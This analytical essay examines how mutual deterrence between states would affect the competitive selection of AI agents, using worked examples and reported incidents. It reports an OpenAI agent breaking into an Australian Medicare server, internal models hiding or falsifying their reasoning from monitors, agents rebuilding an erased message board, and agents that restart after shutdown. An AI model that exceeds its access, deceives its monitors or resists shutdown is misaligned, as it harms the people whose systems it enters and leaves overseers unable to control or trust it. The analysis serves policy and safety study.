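Nuclear strategists call a version of this problem the stability-instability paradox. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder set out the reasoning in 1965. If two nuclear powers are both confident that neither will start a nuclear war, a smaller war looks safer to each of them, so nuclear stability can permit more conflict below the nuclear level. Writers on the subject often cite the 1999 war in Kargil, a district in Kashmir. India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons the year before. Pakistani troops crossed into territory that India held in Kargil, and the two countries fought for about two months without using their nuclear weapons.

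Snyder also argued the opposite. A small war might grow step by step into a nuclear one, and leaders who fear this will avoid small wars too. Stability at the nuclear level therefore encourages smaller conflicts only when both sides expect them to stay non-nuclear.

Rivals can show restraint in one choice while competing in another. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a simple game in which building nuclear weapons costs a country 1, and a country that builds them alone takes 2 from its rival. A lone builder therefore gains 1 and its rival loses 2. If both build, neither can take anything and each loses 1. Each country does better by building whatever the other does, so both build. Using the weapons is a different game, in which each country prefers restraint as long as the other is also restrained. The superpowers could therefore refrain from nuclear war for decades while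 spending heavily on new warheads.

The paradox carries over to AI only if deterrence works well enough to make the top level stable. If governments doubt that sabotage would stop a rival, they will go on racing, and the lower-level competition will take place alongside that race. The doubts about detection and red lines make this a serious possibility.

If deterrence works, AI leaves more room for competition below the deterrence threshold than nuclear weapons did. No strategist recommended the Kargil war as an outlet for rivalry, but Hendrycks and colleagues want states to compete in adopting AI and to leave everyday AI services alone. Both sides would therefore know in advance that much of this competition was safe from attack. Snyder's second argument, about escalation, has little force here because nobody expects a bank's new customer-service agent to cause a conflict to escalate.

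Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum come close to the paradox in two places. They point out that large numbers of autonomous weapons, such as small drones, could do great damage without obviously crossing a nuclear red line, until the victim threatens military force to stop them. They also suggest that countries under mutual deterrence would want AI systems that strongly favour their own side, monitor rivals and push back by every means short of escalation. Developers would then have reason to build systems that seek power. If so, deterrence would help select for one of the traits that most worry Hendrycks. They fairly add that countries would train their systems to serve national interests anyway, so the extra effect of deterrence is unclear.

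The same qualification applies to most of the redirected competition, because countries racing towards superintelligence would also buy drones and encourage firms to use AI, some more urgently because they expected a war. Deterrence worsens selection among deployed agents only to the extent that it moves money, chips and engineers from the race into deployment, or makes aggressive uses of AI feel safer. Both effects are plausible for armies and intelligence services. For a retailer choosing software, only the shift of resources is likely to matter, perhaps by making agents cheaper and more numerous.

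The two levels are also harder to separate than they were in nuclear strategy. An army cannot turn tanks into nuclear warheads, but a country that builds more chip factories and better programming agents moves closer to an intelligence recursion even if it has no plan for one. Vigorous lower-level competition could eventually undermine the stability that made it safe. Governments that see this coming might restrain the lower-level competition as well, or start sabotaging projects they had agreed to tolerate.

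### Conditions on adoption

Hendrycks and colleagues attach safeguards to the competition they encourage, which is the best reply to the worry about redirection. They think a person may not need to approve every minor engagement, but they want explicit human approval for severe or escalatory attacks. For drones, they suggest crisis hotlines and regular exchanges between armed forces, so that a stray aircraft near a disputed border does not start a war. They also propose legal duties for agents, such as taking reasonable care and not lying. When they match dangers with responses, they list better forecasts for decision-makers and the duties that agents owe to the people they serve as measures against erosion of control, but they do not list faster adoption.

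If countries adopted the safeguards along with the technology, faster adoption would not have to favour loosely constrained agents. Suppliers could compete on speed, price and quality while keeping their agents within the same limits, much as airlines compete on fares but still undergo safety inspections.

The rule on human approval has a good chance of surviving competition. A country that lets its AI systems escalate a conflict on their own may act faster, but it also risks a war it did not choose. Each side has a selfish reason to keep a person in charge of the gravest decisions, unless it believes the few seconds' delay would make it lose the war. That belief becomes more tempting as weapons get faster, and neither side can easily check whether the other's officers are reviewing recommendations or just clicking through them.

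But such a rule covers few of the choices that drive selection among agents. An army that requires a general's approval for a missile strike still has to choose agents to analyse images, plan supply routes and rank targets. One agent may stop to flag doubtful cases, and another may answer confidently at once. If commanders prefer the second, it will spread through the army without ever making a grave decision, and it will shape what the general sees when asked to approve a strike. A duty of care would address this more directly, if somebody enforced it and could tell unwarranted confidence from skill.

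### How much relief would be enough?

The example of 80 strict and 20 loose deployments gives an idea of what easier competition could achieve. There, each loose deployment left 1.2 successors a round for every one that a strict deployment left. Suppose deterrence halves that advantage, so that loose deployments leave 1.1. The ratio of loose to strict agents starts at 0.25, and after ten rounds it is:

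0.25 × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

The loose share is then 0.65/1.65, or 39%, instead of 61%. The table adds one case in which a drive for faster adoption raises the figure to 1.3 and another in which the advantage disappears. All the figures are illustrative.

| Successors per loose deployment | Loose share after 10 rounds | Loose share after 20 rounds | First round with a loose majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 78% | 98% | 6 |
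| 1.2 | 61% | 91% | 8 |
| 1.1 | 39% | 63% | 15 |
| 1.0 | 20% | 20% | Never |

Halving the advantage roughly doubles the time loose agents need to become the majority. If firms reconsider their agents once a year, this happens in year 15 instead of year 8, and seven years is long enough to pass a law or develop better tests. But the share of loose agents is still rising at the end of the table, and it will keep rising as long as they have any advantage.

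It is also generous to assume that deterrence halves the advantage everywhere, because most firms compete mainly at home. Suppose it does so in only a quarter of deployments, such as those at military suppliers, and that firms copy only others in their own group. In that quarter, 5 loose deployments grow to about 13 in ten rounds, alongside 20 strict ones. In the other three quarters, 15 loose deployments grow to about 93, alongside 60 strict ones. Loose agents then make up 57% of the total, compared with 61% without any deterrence.

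## What deterrence does to the speed of change and the variety of agents

According to Hendrycks, fast adaptation and a large number of varied AIs intensify selection, as competition does. Whether deterrence can limit either depends on who is doing AI research. People now direct that research with help from AI systems, but in an intelligence recursion, AI systems would do it alone. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that if deterrence holds long enough, states will eventually supervise a slow recursion together.

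### Before a recursion

Deployed agents change when firms move them to a developer's new model, fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples), or copy a competitor's set-up. Any of these changes can start a new round of selection, because buyers have something new to compare.

Fine-tuning and imitation happen in thousands of firms and need few chips, so a foreign government has no useful target there. New models come from large laboratories, which a foreign government could threaten. But the threat is meant to prevent a recursion, which Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish from the AI-assisted research that laboratories do now. A company could release better models for years without starting one. Only a much earlier red line, such as the limits on chips that Abecassis prefers, would slow ordinary releases.

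Even then, many rounds of selection would remain. In the example of 80 strict and 20 loose deployments, loose agents reach 61% after ten rounds. If new frontier models prompt four of those rounds, and price cuts, fine-tuning and imitation prompt the other six, deterrence that halves the number of frontier releases would still leave eight rounds. The ratio of loose to strict agents would then be 0.25 × 1.2⁸ ≈ 1.07, so loose agents would make up 52% of the total.

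Slower releases might also make firms pay more attention to how they set up their agents. When every supplier offers much the same model, adjusting an agent's permissions and limits becomes one of the few ways to get ahead of a competitor.

### More agents without better models

The number of agents can grow quickly even if the best models stop improving. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI published Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, which estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold, so the same amount of computing power could do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by You, reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

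Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that this hardware could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model. Because a shortage of fast memory limits the production of AI chips, they used projected memory shipments from 2025 to 2027 to work out how many chips manufacturers could make, then multiplied that by the number of agents each chip can run at once. Working day and night, the agents using the most capable models would put in as many hours a week as 140 to 700 million full-time employees.

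Li and Bye estimate how many agents could be run. The number in use could be lower if data centres open late or customers want fewer agents. But the estimate assumes today's models, so it would still hold if every laboratory stopped training better ones.

A larger population does not by itself make selection faster. If 100 deployments become 460 in a single round, and each loose deployment still leaves 1.2 successors for every one that a strict deployment leaves, the loose share rises from 20% to 23.1%, the same as without the growth. But the number of loose agents rises from 20 to about 106 instead of 24, so there are more opportunities for them to break the law.

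Rare variants also become more likely to appear, and one that spreads easily may need to appear only once. If one deployment in ten million has some unusual and dangerous combination of tools and permissions, 100 million agents would include about 10 such deployments, and 1.9 billion would include about 190.

Prices may also increase the variety of agents. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. Demand could still exceed the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that the best models would then become more expensive and everyday users would move to smaller, cheaper ones, which would soon match today's best. Users would probably spread across more models. Holding back the leading laboratories could have a similar effect, because more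 developers would have time to catch up.

Variety has benefits too. Hendrycks compares a varied population of AIs to a field planted with several kinds of seed so that one disease cannot destroy the whole crop. A government that allowed only two or three models would weaken selection, but a fault in one of them could disable much of the economy at once.

### A recursion as a selection process

A recursion would involve a whole population of AIs, rather than the single self-rewriting AI that earlier writers often imagined. Hendrycks and colleagues list the need to "steer a population of rapidly evolving AIs" among the problems that have no purely technical solution. Deterrence would therefore directly target a process of selection.

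They do not test a recursion against Lewontin's conditions, but it would probably meet all three. Thousands of AI researchers would propose different successors. Those successors would inherit designs, training data and perhaps safeguards from the systems before them. The project would then give more computing power to the candidates that did best in its tests.

A recursion could make selection extremely fast. Consider the same starting shares and the same advantage for loose agents as before, in a laboratory that normally replaces its research agents twice a year. After a year at the normal pace, the loose share is 26%. If a recursion makes research ten times faster, 20 generations fit into that year, and the loose share reaches 91%. Hendrycks wrote in 2023 that the number of generations matters more than the time that passes. He expected the least constrained systems to improve fastest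 and to drift furthest from what their designers intended.

Safeguards would slow a recursion. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest training each AI to be honest and to concentrate on its immediate task, cutting the data centre off from outside networks, and having AIs check one another's code. These measures use computing power that could otherwise go to research, and thorough human review would hold the whole project to human speed. The safeguards would also have to change as quickly as the AIs, so AIs would have to help design them. Developers in a hurry would be tempted to favour candidates that needed less checking. This is dangerous because, in Harris's model, giving computing power to whatever looks good also rewards deception.

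If deterrence prevents a recursion, it keeps short generations, a huge number of candidates and a race between states from combining. This is the best argument that deterrence can curb selection among AI agents. It applies to the wider market as well as to the AI agents doing the research, because their owner might sell the resulting models, which could carry harmful traits acquired during the recursion.

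Deterrence protects only if it stops the recursion altogether. A threat doesn't change which traits a recursion favours once it is under way. It could even make matters worse, because a government that started one in secret would want to finish before its rivals noticed, and so would have a reason to skip the slowest safeguards.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to push a rival towards less risky methods. If people keep reviewing every generation, the rounds of selection will stay long. But a laboratory could also choose methods that only look less recursive, with a few people nominally in charge while the generations get shorter.

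### How much of AI research is automated?

The available figures suggest that laboratories are moving towards a recursion, but not how close they are. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay. Twelve monthly doublings would multiply this use by 4,096, so the pace is unlikely to last long.

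Neither figure measures what share of the research AI systems do on their own. Researchers also have to decide which questions are worth asking and whether to trust a result, and an agent may write all the code for an experiment that a person designed. Heavier use may also come from researchers running the same task many times and keeping the best attempt.

But selection can happen before AI research is fully automated. If researchers prefer agents that report success confidently, those agents will write more of the code and prepare more of the data for the next model. The next model could pick up some of their habits this way, much as OpenAI suspects that training passed on a habit of improvising message boards. Deterrence aimed at fully autonomous research would not interfere with this.

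### After the standoff

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI will make countries richer during the standoff, that leaders will see more to gain from trade and good relations, and that tensions will ease. States could then let a recursion go ahead slowly under joint supervision, with little tolerance for risk and an agreement on how to share the benefits.

Selection within such a project could resemble dog breeding much more than today's market does. A small group of supervisors would control which systems had successors and could examine each generation before allowing the next. With no rival forcing them to hurry, they would have time to look for harmful traits, though they would still need to recognise them.

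The market would have been selecting agents throughout the standoff. In the worked example, loose agents make up 61% of deployments after a ten-round standoff and 91% after twenty rounds. The joint project would probably use some of these agents to write code and prepare data, and it might also need AI inspectors. Hendrycks and colleagues propose AI systems that would examine a facility's code on site and report only whether the facility was following the rules, so that states could check on each other without learning secrets. States would be wise to develop these inspectors separately from market agents, because the market may have favoured agents that tell clients what they want to hear.

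Unwanted agents would also be harder to remove by then. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that people may eventually be unable to separate essential infrastructure from AI without risking collapse. Yet they also expect wealth to improve relations between states, and that wealth comes from the same spread of AI through the economy that creates this dependence. By the time two governments trusted each other enough to begin a joint recursion, both might be unable to do without the agents running their ports and power stations.

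### What a delay is worth

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that delay is valuable because safety research takes time, even if AI systems do most of the work. Delay could also limit how far selection goes. In the worked example, if a policy cuts the number of rounds in a decade from ten to five, the final ratio of loose to strict agents is 0.25 × 1.2⁵ ≈ 0.62, so loose agents make up 38% of deployments instead of 61%.

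Halving the number of rounds has almost the same effect as halving the advantage of loose agents, which left them with 39% after ten rounds. At full advantage, the ratio of loose agents to other agents grows by a factor of about 6.2 over ten rounds. Loose agents still gain either way, but the ratio grows by a factor of only about 2.5 (the square root of 6.2) with half the rounds and about 2.6 with half the advantage.

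The benefit therefore depends on what people do with the extra time. Suppose that after ten years regulators introduce a test that exposes loose agents, so that each one leaves 0.9 successors for every one a strict agent leaves. The table shows how long the loose share takes to fall back to 20%.

| Pace of selection | Loose share when the test arrives | Rounds to return to 20% | Years to return to 20% |
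|---|---|---|---|
| One round a year throughout | 61% | About 17 | About 17 |
| One round every two years throughout | 38% | About 9 | About 17 |
| One round every two years until the test, then one a year | 38% | About 9 | About 9 |

Slower selection keeps the share of loose agents lower throughout, but it does not speed recovery if the slow pace continues, because strict agents also spread more slowly. The best outcome comes from slow change before the test exists and faster change afterwards. Threatening a foreign recursion is a poor way to achieve this because it has little effect on how often customers reconsider their agents.

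### Slowing down without sabotage

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed a delay that involves no threats. In an earlier interview, *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he said AI development could not be paused because geopolitical adversaries would carry on and investors with trillions of dollars would resist. He preferred safety measures that would slow progress only slightly, and gave the example of accepting 9% economic growth instead of 10% as a kind of insurance.

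By September 2026, Amodei had gone further, calling in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that commercial incentives could make its risks worse. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* highlighted his warning that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026), more than 1,000 AI workers had petitioned the American government for restraint, and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported a voluntary slowdown.

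In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among them a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to deter essentially the same process by threatening each other, whereas the speed limit would restrain it through a country's own laws.

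Unlike deterrence, pacing covers ordinary model releases as well as a recursion, and it doesn't require anyone to decide whether a rival's data centre is dangerous enough to attack. Its weakness is that a slowdown in one country does not bind another. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risks very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

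If deterrence worked, it could help with this disagreement. The United States and China could each slow their own laboratories with less fear that the other would use the time to get ahead. That would resemble the slow, joint progress that IAPS describes.

But pacing and deterrence both mainly concern the capabilities of the best models. Amodei himself expects progress to still seem fast. Firms would keep fine-tuning the models they had, chip factories would keep adding capacity, and companies spending less on research could spend more on finding customers. The delay would affect the mix of agents only if somebody used it to test them, restrict them or help buyers tell them apart.

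### Smaller, scattered and hardened sites

Threats against large, visible AI projects could also favour projects that are hard to find or destroy. In the earlier example, the attack removed the same share of strict and loose agents, so it did not affect selection. The result is different if some agents are easier to hit than others. Suppose that 80 deployments run in one large data centre and 20 are scattered over many small ones. An attack disables half of the first group but only a tenth of the second, leaving 40 and 18. The scattered share rises from 20% to 31%, and a second attack of the same kind would raise it to 45%. Companies that expected an attack might move their agents beforehand.

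Scattered projects could produce a wider variety of agents, especially if separate teams trained their own models and could not easily share their work. The threat would also favour methods that need fewer chips, and many more developers could use those methods once they became known. But developers already have commercial reasons to make models cheap and efficient, so deterrence would only add to an existing trend.

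The greater danger is that protecting an agent from an enemy could make it harder for its owner to control. Hendrycks's point that selection favours agents that are hard to remove applies both to agents a business depends on and to an agent that restarts at another site when its data centre goes down. Such an agent may restart whether a foreign army or its own operator cut the power. Lo and Zhao's safeguard against harmful systems relies on people choosing what to restore after a failure, so it would not work against agents that restored themselves. A well-designed system could require its owner's permission to restart, but checking for permission takes time and may fail during an attack.

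Sabotage can also create new variants. Hendrycks and colleagues mention poisoning training data and corrupting a model's parameters, and point out that developers may mistake the damage for an ordinary fault because training is already unpredictable. A developer who didn't notice the damage might release the model or use it to train another. In the Price equation, this is a change in transmission. The change could make agents safer or more dangerous, and the saboteur could not be sure which.

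Hendrycks and Khoja reply that hardening a project is expensive and would reveal a rival's hostile intentions. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and push total spending into the hundreds of billions of dollars. The centre would be very difficult to expand and would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal staff, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states agree not to build such fortifications, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in their 1972 treaty.

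This reply is convincing for bunkers but less so for scattering. Companies open new data centres for ordinary commercial reasons, so another one is little evidence of its owner's plans. Scattering would also be harder for some companies than others. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. An American company could more easily divide its chips among many sites, while a Chinese one might need most of its chips in one place to train a leading model.

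Agents are much easier to spread across data centres than training is, because each agent needs only a small part of a data centre and can work separately from the others. Their owners would have little reason to move them if they believed foreign powers would spare everyday AI services, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. Owners who doubted this might start to pay more for agents that keep running when a site fails. Banks and hospitals may want such agents anyway, to get through ordinary power cuts.

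## Whether governments control the projects they would have to stop

To deter an AI project, a state normally threatens the rival government, which orders a company to stop, and the company shuts down the agents doing the research. The governments that faced nuclear threats during the Cold War owned the missiles themselves. But private companies own the leading American AI models, so a government that wants to give in to a threat may be unable to.

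The rival may then attack anyway, because sabotage damages a data centre whether or not the government approved of the work inside. But deterrence is supposed to make the attack unnecessary. The rival could also mistake a government's inability to stop a project for a refusal to stop it. If American officials told China that they had no legal way to stop a company, Chinese officials would have little reason to believe them.

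A rival state could try threatening the company itself. The managers are as able as a cabinet to weigh the loss of a data centre, and they might decide that an intelligence recursion wasn't worth it. But they might also count on their government to defend them or pay for the damage, and they would know that their American competitors stood to gain if they alone stopped.

### A voluntary accord

The United States currently relies on its AI companies to cooperate. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking them to give the government early access to their models. The order allows 30 days for this voluntary review, down from 90 in an earlier version, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

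In September, Trump signed the White House Accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

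The Accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. One purpose of the controls, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, is to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

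These commitments would do little to help a government that had to stop a project. They remain voluntary, each company hires its own auditor, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. None of the commitments with set dates mentions automated AI research or lets officials order a halt. Microsoft and Amazon, which rent out a large share of AI companies' computing power, are not among the six. The Accord is weaker than even the light-touch legislation that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, which would require some testing.

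The task force may still help officials learn what AI companies are doing. Its chair, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence, so the official who would warn the president about a foreign threat already meets the companies that the threat would concern. An auditor who noticed that a company had handed its research over to AI systems could at least report it, if the auditor's contract with the company allowed that.

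The government is also a customer. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks. This gives officials some influence, because they can switch suppliers, but it also gives them a reason to avoid a quarrel with a company whose systems their own analysts and officers use.

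### Models that stay inside the company

Officials can only halt a project they know about, and few outsiders may have seen the most capable models. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. An Anthropic mathematician used one such model, an unreleased version of Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years.

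Many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. Some want to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts the company. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases. In both replies, the company itself would decide when to hold back.

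If a laboratory kept its strongest models for internal use, customers couldn't choose among them, so the most capable variants would not spread through the market. But the laboratory would still select among them, and the variants it chose could pass on their behavior to the models it sold. The strongest agents would also be working where a recursion could begin.

Internal use would also make deterrence harder. Pre-release government reviews would miss models that developers never meant to release. A foreign intelligence service would underestimate a company if it judged the company by its products, and might overestimate it if it relied on rumours. Either mistake is dangerous when the response is sabotage. OpenAI and Anthropic could reduce the risk by telling their own government what they have, but officials would then hold secrets that rivals would try hard to steal.

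A company's own knowledge of its agents may also be unreliable. Developers have long monitored models by reading the reasoning the models write before acting. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it to satisfy the people checking. A company could then sincerely but wrongly assure its government that its agents were under control.

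### China's hold over its companies

China's leaders face fewer legal obstacles than American leaders when they want to stop a company. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted what investors had expected to be the largest share sale in history, by the financial technology company Ant Group, two days before trading was due to begin. No American regulator has intervened against an AI company in this way.

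But a government that can stop a company may not know when to do so. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, Chinese companies must assess the security of many public AI services and register the algorithms behind them. The rules emphasise the content these services might produce for the public, and they exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A laboratory could therefore run an internal research agent without a security assessment or registration under these rules. Chinese officials can learn about such projects in other ways, including through Communist Party committees inside companies, though committee members may not understand a training run any better than foreign spies do.

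If the Chinese government can stop its companies more easily than the American government can stop its own, mutual deterrence becomes lopsided. American officials could reasonably treat any large Chinese project as one the leadership had chosen to allow. Chinese officials would have to ask whether an American promise of restraint bound anyone except the officials who made it. They might demand evidence that American companies had stopped, or prefer sabotage to an agreement.

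China's leaders also want their companies to succeed. They could halt a company's work on recursive self-improvement because they feared an American attack, then encourage the same company to sell agents to every factory and ministry in the country. Even if they firmly control a laboratory, they may not want to control which agents its customers choose.

### From a Medicare portal to the prime minister

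Finally, stopping a project depends on the company's control over its own agents. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives an unusually exact account of who knew what and when, based on documents later presented to the Australian parliament.

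OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. Early on 19 June, it turned to the Medicare website, found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password, and retrieved public and non-public data. It also created a small test file on the server and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records, deleted anything or set up lasting access.

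The incident occurred during internal training and evaluation, not in deployment, according to OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The agent lacked safeguards that public models usually have, but its task was an ordinary one that a customer might have set.

The news took three months to reach the top of the Australian government:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
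|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare website | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency in charge, see the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has learned of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 92 days. It apparently took up to 54 days to identify the breach, which it found only by reviewing billions of earlier training and evaluation runs, and then another 29 days to write to the agency. A dedicated emergency contact in the Australian government might have saved most of the last nine days, but not the first 83.

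Such delays would matter much more in a recursion. If AI systems made research ten times faster, 92 days would yield as much progress as about two and a half years at the old pace. By the time a government learned of the recursion, most of what it wanted to prevent could already have happened.

The comparison has limits, however. One intruding agent was a tiny event among billions of runs, whereas a recursion would use a large share of a company's chips, and its managers would probably know they had started it. Also, a rival would threaten the United States over OpenAI's research, not Australia, because OpenAI is an American company. The delay is better evidence about slow, unplanned changes, because if researchers gradually let agents do more of their work, managers may never make a decision that would prompt them to call the government.

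Switching off a recursion might also be simpler than supervising one, because a company can cut power to its own chips without the agents' cooperation. This fails only if agents have put copies or tools elsewhere. The test file on the Medicare server was harmless, but an agent that can write to other people's computers could leave something there that survives a shutdown. In the Hugging Face incident, agents rebuilt a message board that OpenAI had erased, so a company could not safely assume that deleting agents' work would stop them.

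### States that need people less

Officials may lack power or information, but a deeper problem is what governments will want. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of economies, cultures and states in small steps, without any AI system seizing power or any sudden jump in AI ability.

The argument starts from the claim that large institutions serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to work, think and spend. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society has had it. Even the cruellest governments have needed farmers, clerks and soldiers, which limited how badly they could treat everyone at once.

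AI could weaken people's influence over both companies and governments. If machines do most of the work, workers lose the power to strike, and with less income they have less influence over companies as customers. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to give its citizens a say. Companies that profit from automation can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which helps them automate more. Kulveit and colleagues expect decision-makers who resist to be replaced by others who do not. Making each AI system do what its owner wants would not be enough to stop this.

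As a government's revenue shifts from people's wages and spending to AI profits, citizens become easier to ignore and AI companies become harder to close. Suppose a government raises 80 of every 100 units of revenue from wages and spending and 20 from AI profits. A general strike that halves wages and spending would cost it 40 units, and a halt that reduces AI profits by a quarter would cost it 5. If the two shares were reversed, the strike would cost it 10 units and the halt would cost it 20.

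Oil states offer a partial precedent for governments that depend little on their citizens' work. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI use, cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as countries whose rulers depend more on oil income than on their citizens' labour. Its claim that most of their citizens live in abject poverty is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. The comparison works better for political representation, since rulers who need little tax have less reason to bargain with their citizens. But Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, perhaps because its democratic institutions were already strong when it found the oil. A state might therefore keep serving its people if it secured their rights before it stopped needing their work.

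Pensioners are another reason for doubt. In many democracies they receive a large part of public spending although most have stopped working, and politicians who try to cut pensions often lose votes. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in societies that still depend on workers, many of whom are their children or expect to retire themselves. Nobody knows whether votes alone would protect people if hardly anyone's work mattered. The shift also has far to go, since by Kulveit and colleagues' own figures labour has received about 60% of American national income for more than a century.

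The argument implies that competition may shape the government that is supposed to restrain it through deterrence. Selection between states is probably slow, because there are few of them and they seldom disappear. Selection inside a state can be much faster, because ministries copy one another's choices of AI agents for summarising intelligence, drafting laws and ranking options. As in an army, the agents that spread may be the ones that sound most confident.

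A small bias in such an agent could decide whether a threat works. In the earlier example, a government halts its project if it thinks the chance of sabotage exceeds 62.5%. If the true chance is 70% but the agents advising the cabinet put it at 50%, the government continues and probably suffers the attack. The bias need not be intentional, since ministers may have kept the agents that told them their projects were secure.

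Yet deterrence could continue even if humans lost their influence, because it doesn't require a government to care about its people. Soviet leaders did not answer to voters, but they wanted their state to survive, and American nuclear weapons gave them a reason to be careful. Two governments that had stopped serving their citizens could still deter each other from building superintelligence, but they would have much less reason to care whether the agents in their economies deceived ordinary people or made them dependent.

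Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend the standoff to last for decades. If it lasted only a few years, many governments would probably still depend on their people's work. The longer deterrence holds, the more time there is for the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### The rising price of switching off

Hendrycks and colleagues give their own reasons to think that governments may lose the ability to act. They expect that as control erodes, AI will become like a power grid, which a country cannot shut off without immense harm. Each year, switching the systems off would deprive people of more of the services and income they live on.

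The same paper therefore assumes that governments can halt an AI project, while predicting that AI will become ever harder to halt. Whether these claims conflict depends on what a government would have to switch off. Threats under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction are aimed at research towards superintelligence. In principle, officials could order a company to stop that research while leaving its agents working in hospitals and banks.

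Developing new models is hard to separate from running existing ones for customers, because the two often share buildings, staff and software. The same chips can serve customers and run experiments, and a company may use the same agents to improve its next model and to repair the one its customers use. The company could argue, perhaps sincerely, that a halt would leave hospitals and banks exposed to hackers whose own AI was still improving. Officials who depended on the company for technical advice would have trouble checking that claim.

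The earlier decision rule measured everything against a halt that cost nothing. Let H be the cost of the halt itself, G the gain from a successful project, C the loss from sabotage and p the chance of sabotage. Halting is the better choice when:

−H > (1 − p) × G − p × C

So p must exceed (G + H)/(G + C). The table gives example values, all with a gain of 100 from success.

| Situation | Cost of halting | Loss from sabotage | Sabotage deters if its chance exceeds |
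|---|---|---|---|
| Research stops and services continue | 0 | 60 | 62.5% |
| The halt interrupts some services | 30 | 60 | 81% |
| The halt costs as much as an attack | 60 | 60 | No chance is high enough |
| The attack would also disable essential services | 30 | 300 | 32.5% |

Dependence can therefore weaken or strengthen deterrence. A government that expects a halt to damage the economy needs to be more certain of sabotage before it will stop a project. But if sabotage would also bring down the systems its hospitals and ports rely on, the government has more to lose, and a much smaller chance of an attack will deter it.

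The stability in the bottom row is frightening because the threat works by putting civilians at risk. Such a threat also conflicts with the advice of Hendrycks and colleagues that states should spare everyday AI services. A rival that followed their advice and attacked only the research would keep the loss closer to 60. Deterrence would then be more humane, but weaker against a government that had much to lose by stopping.

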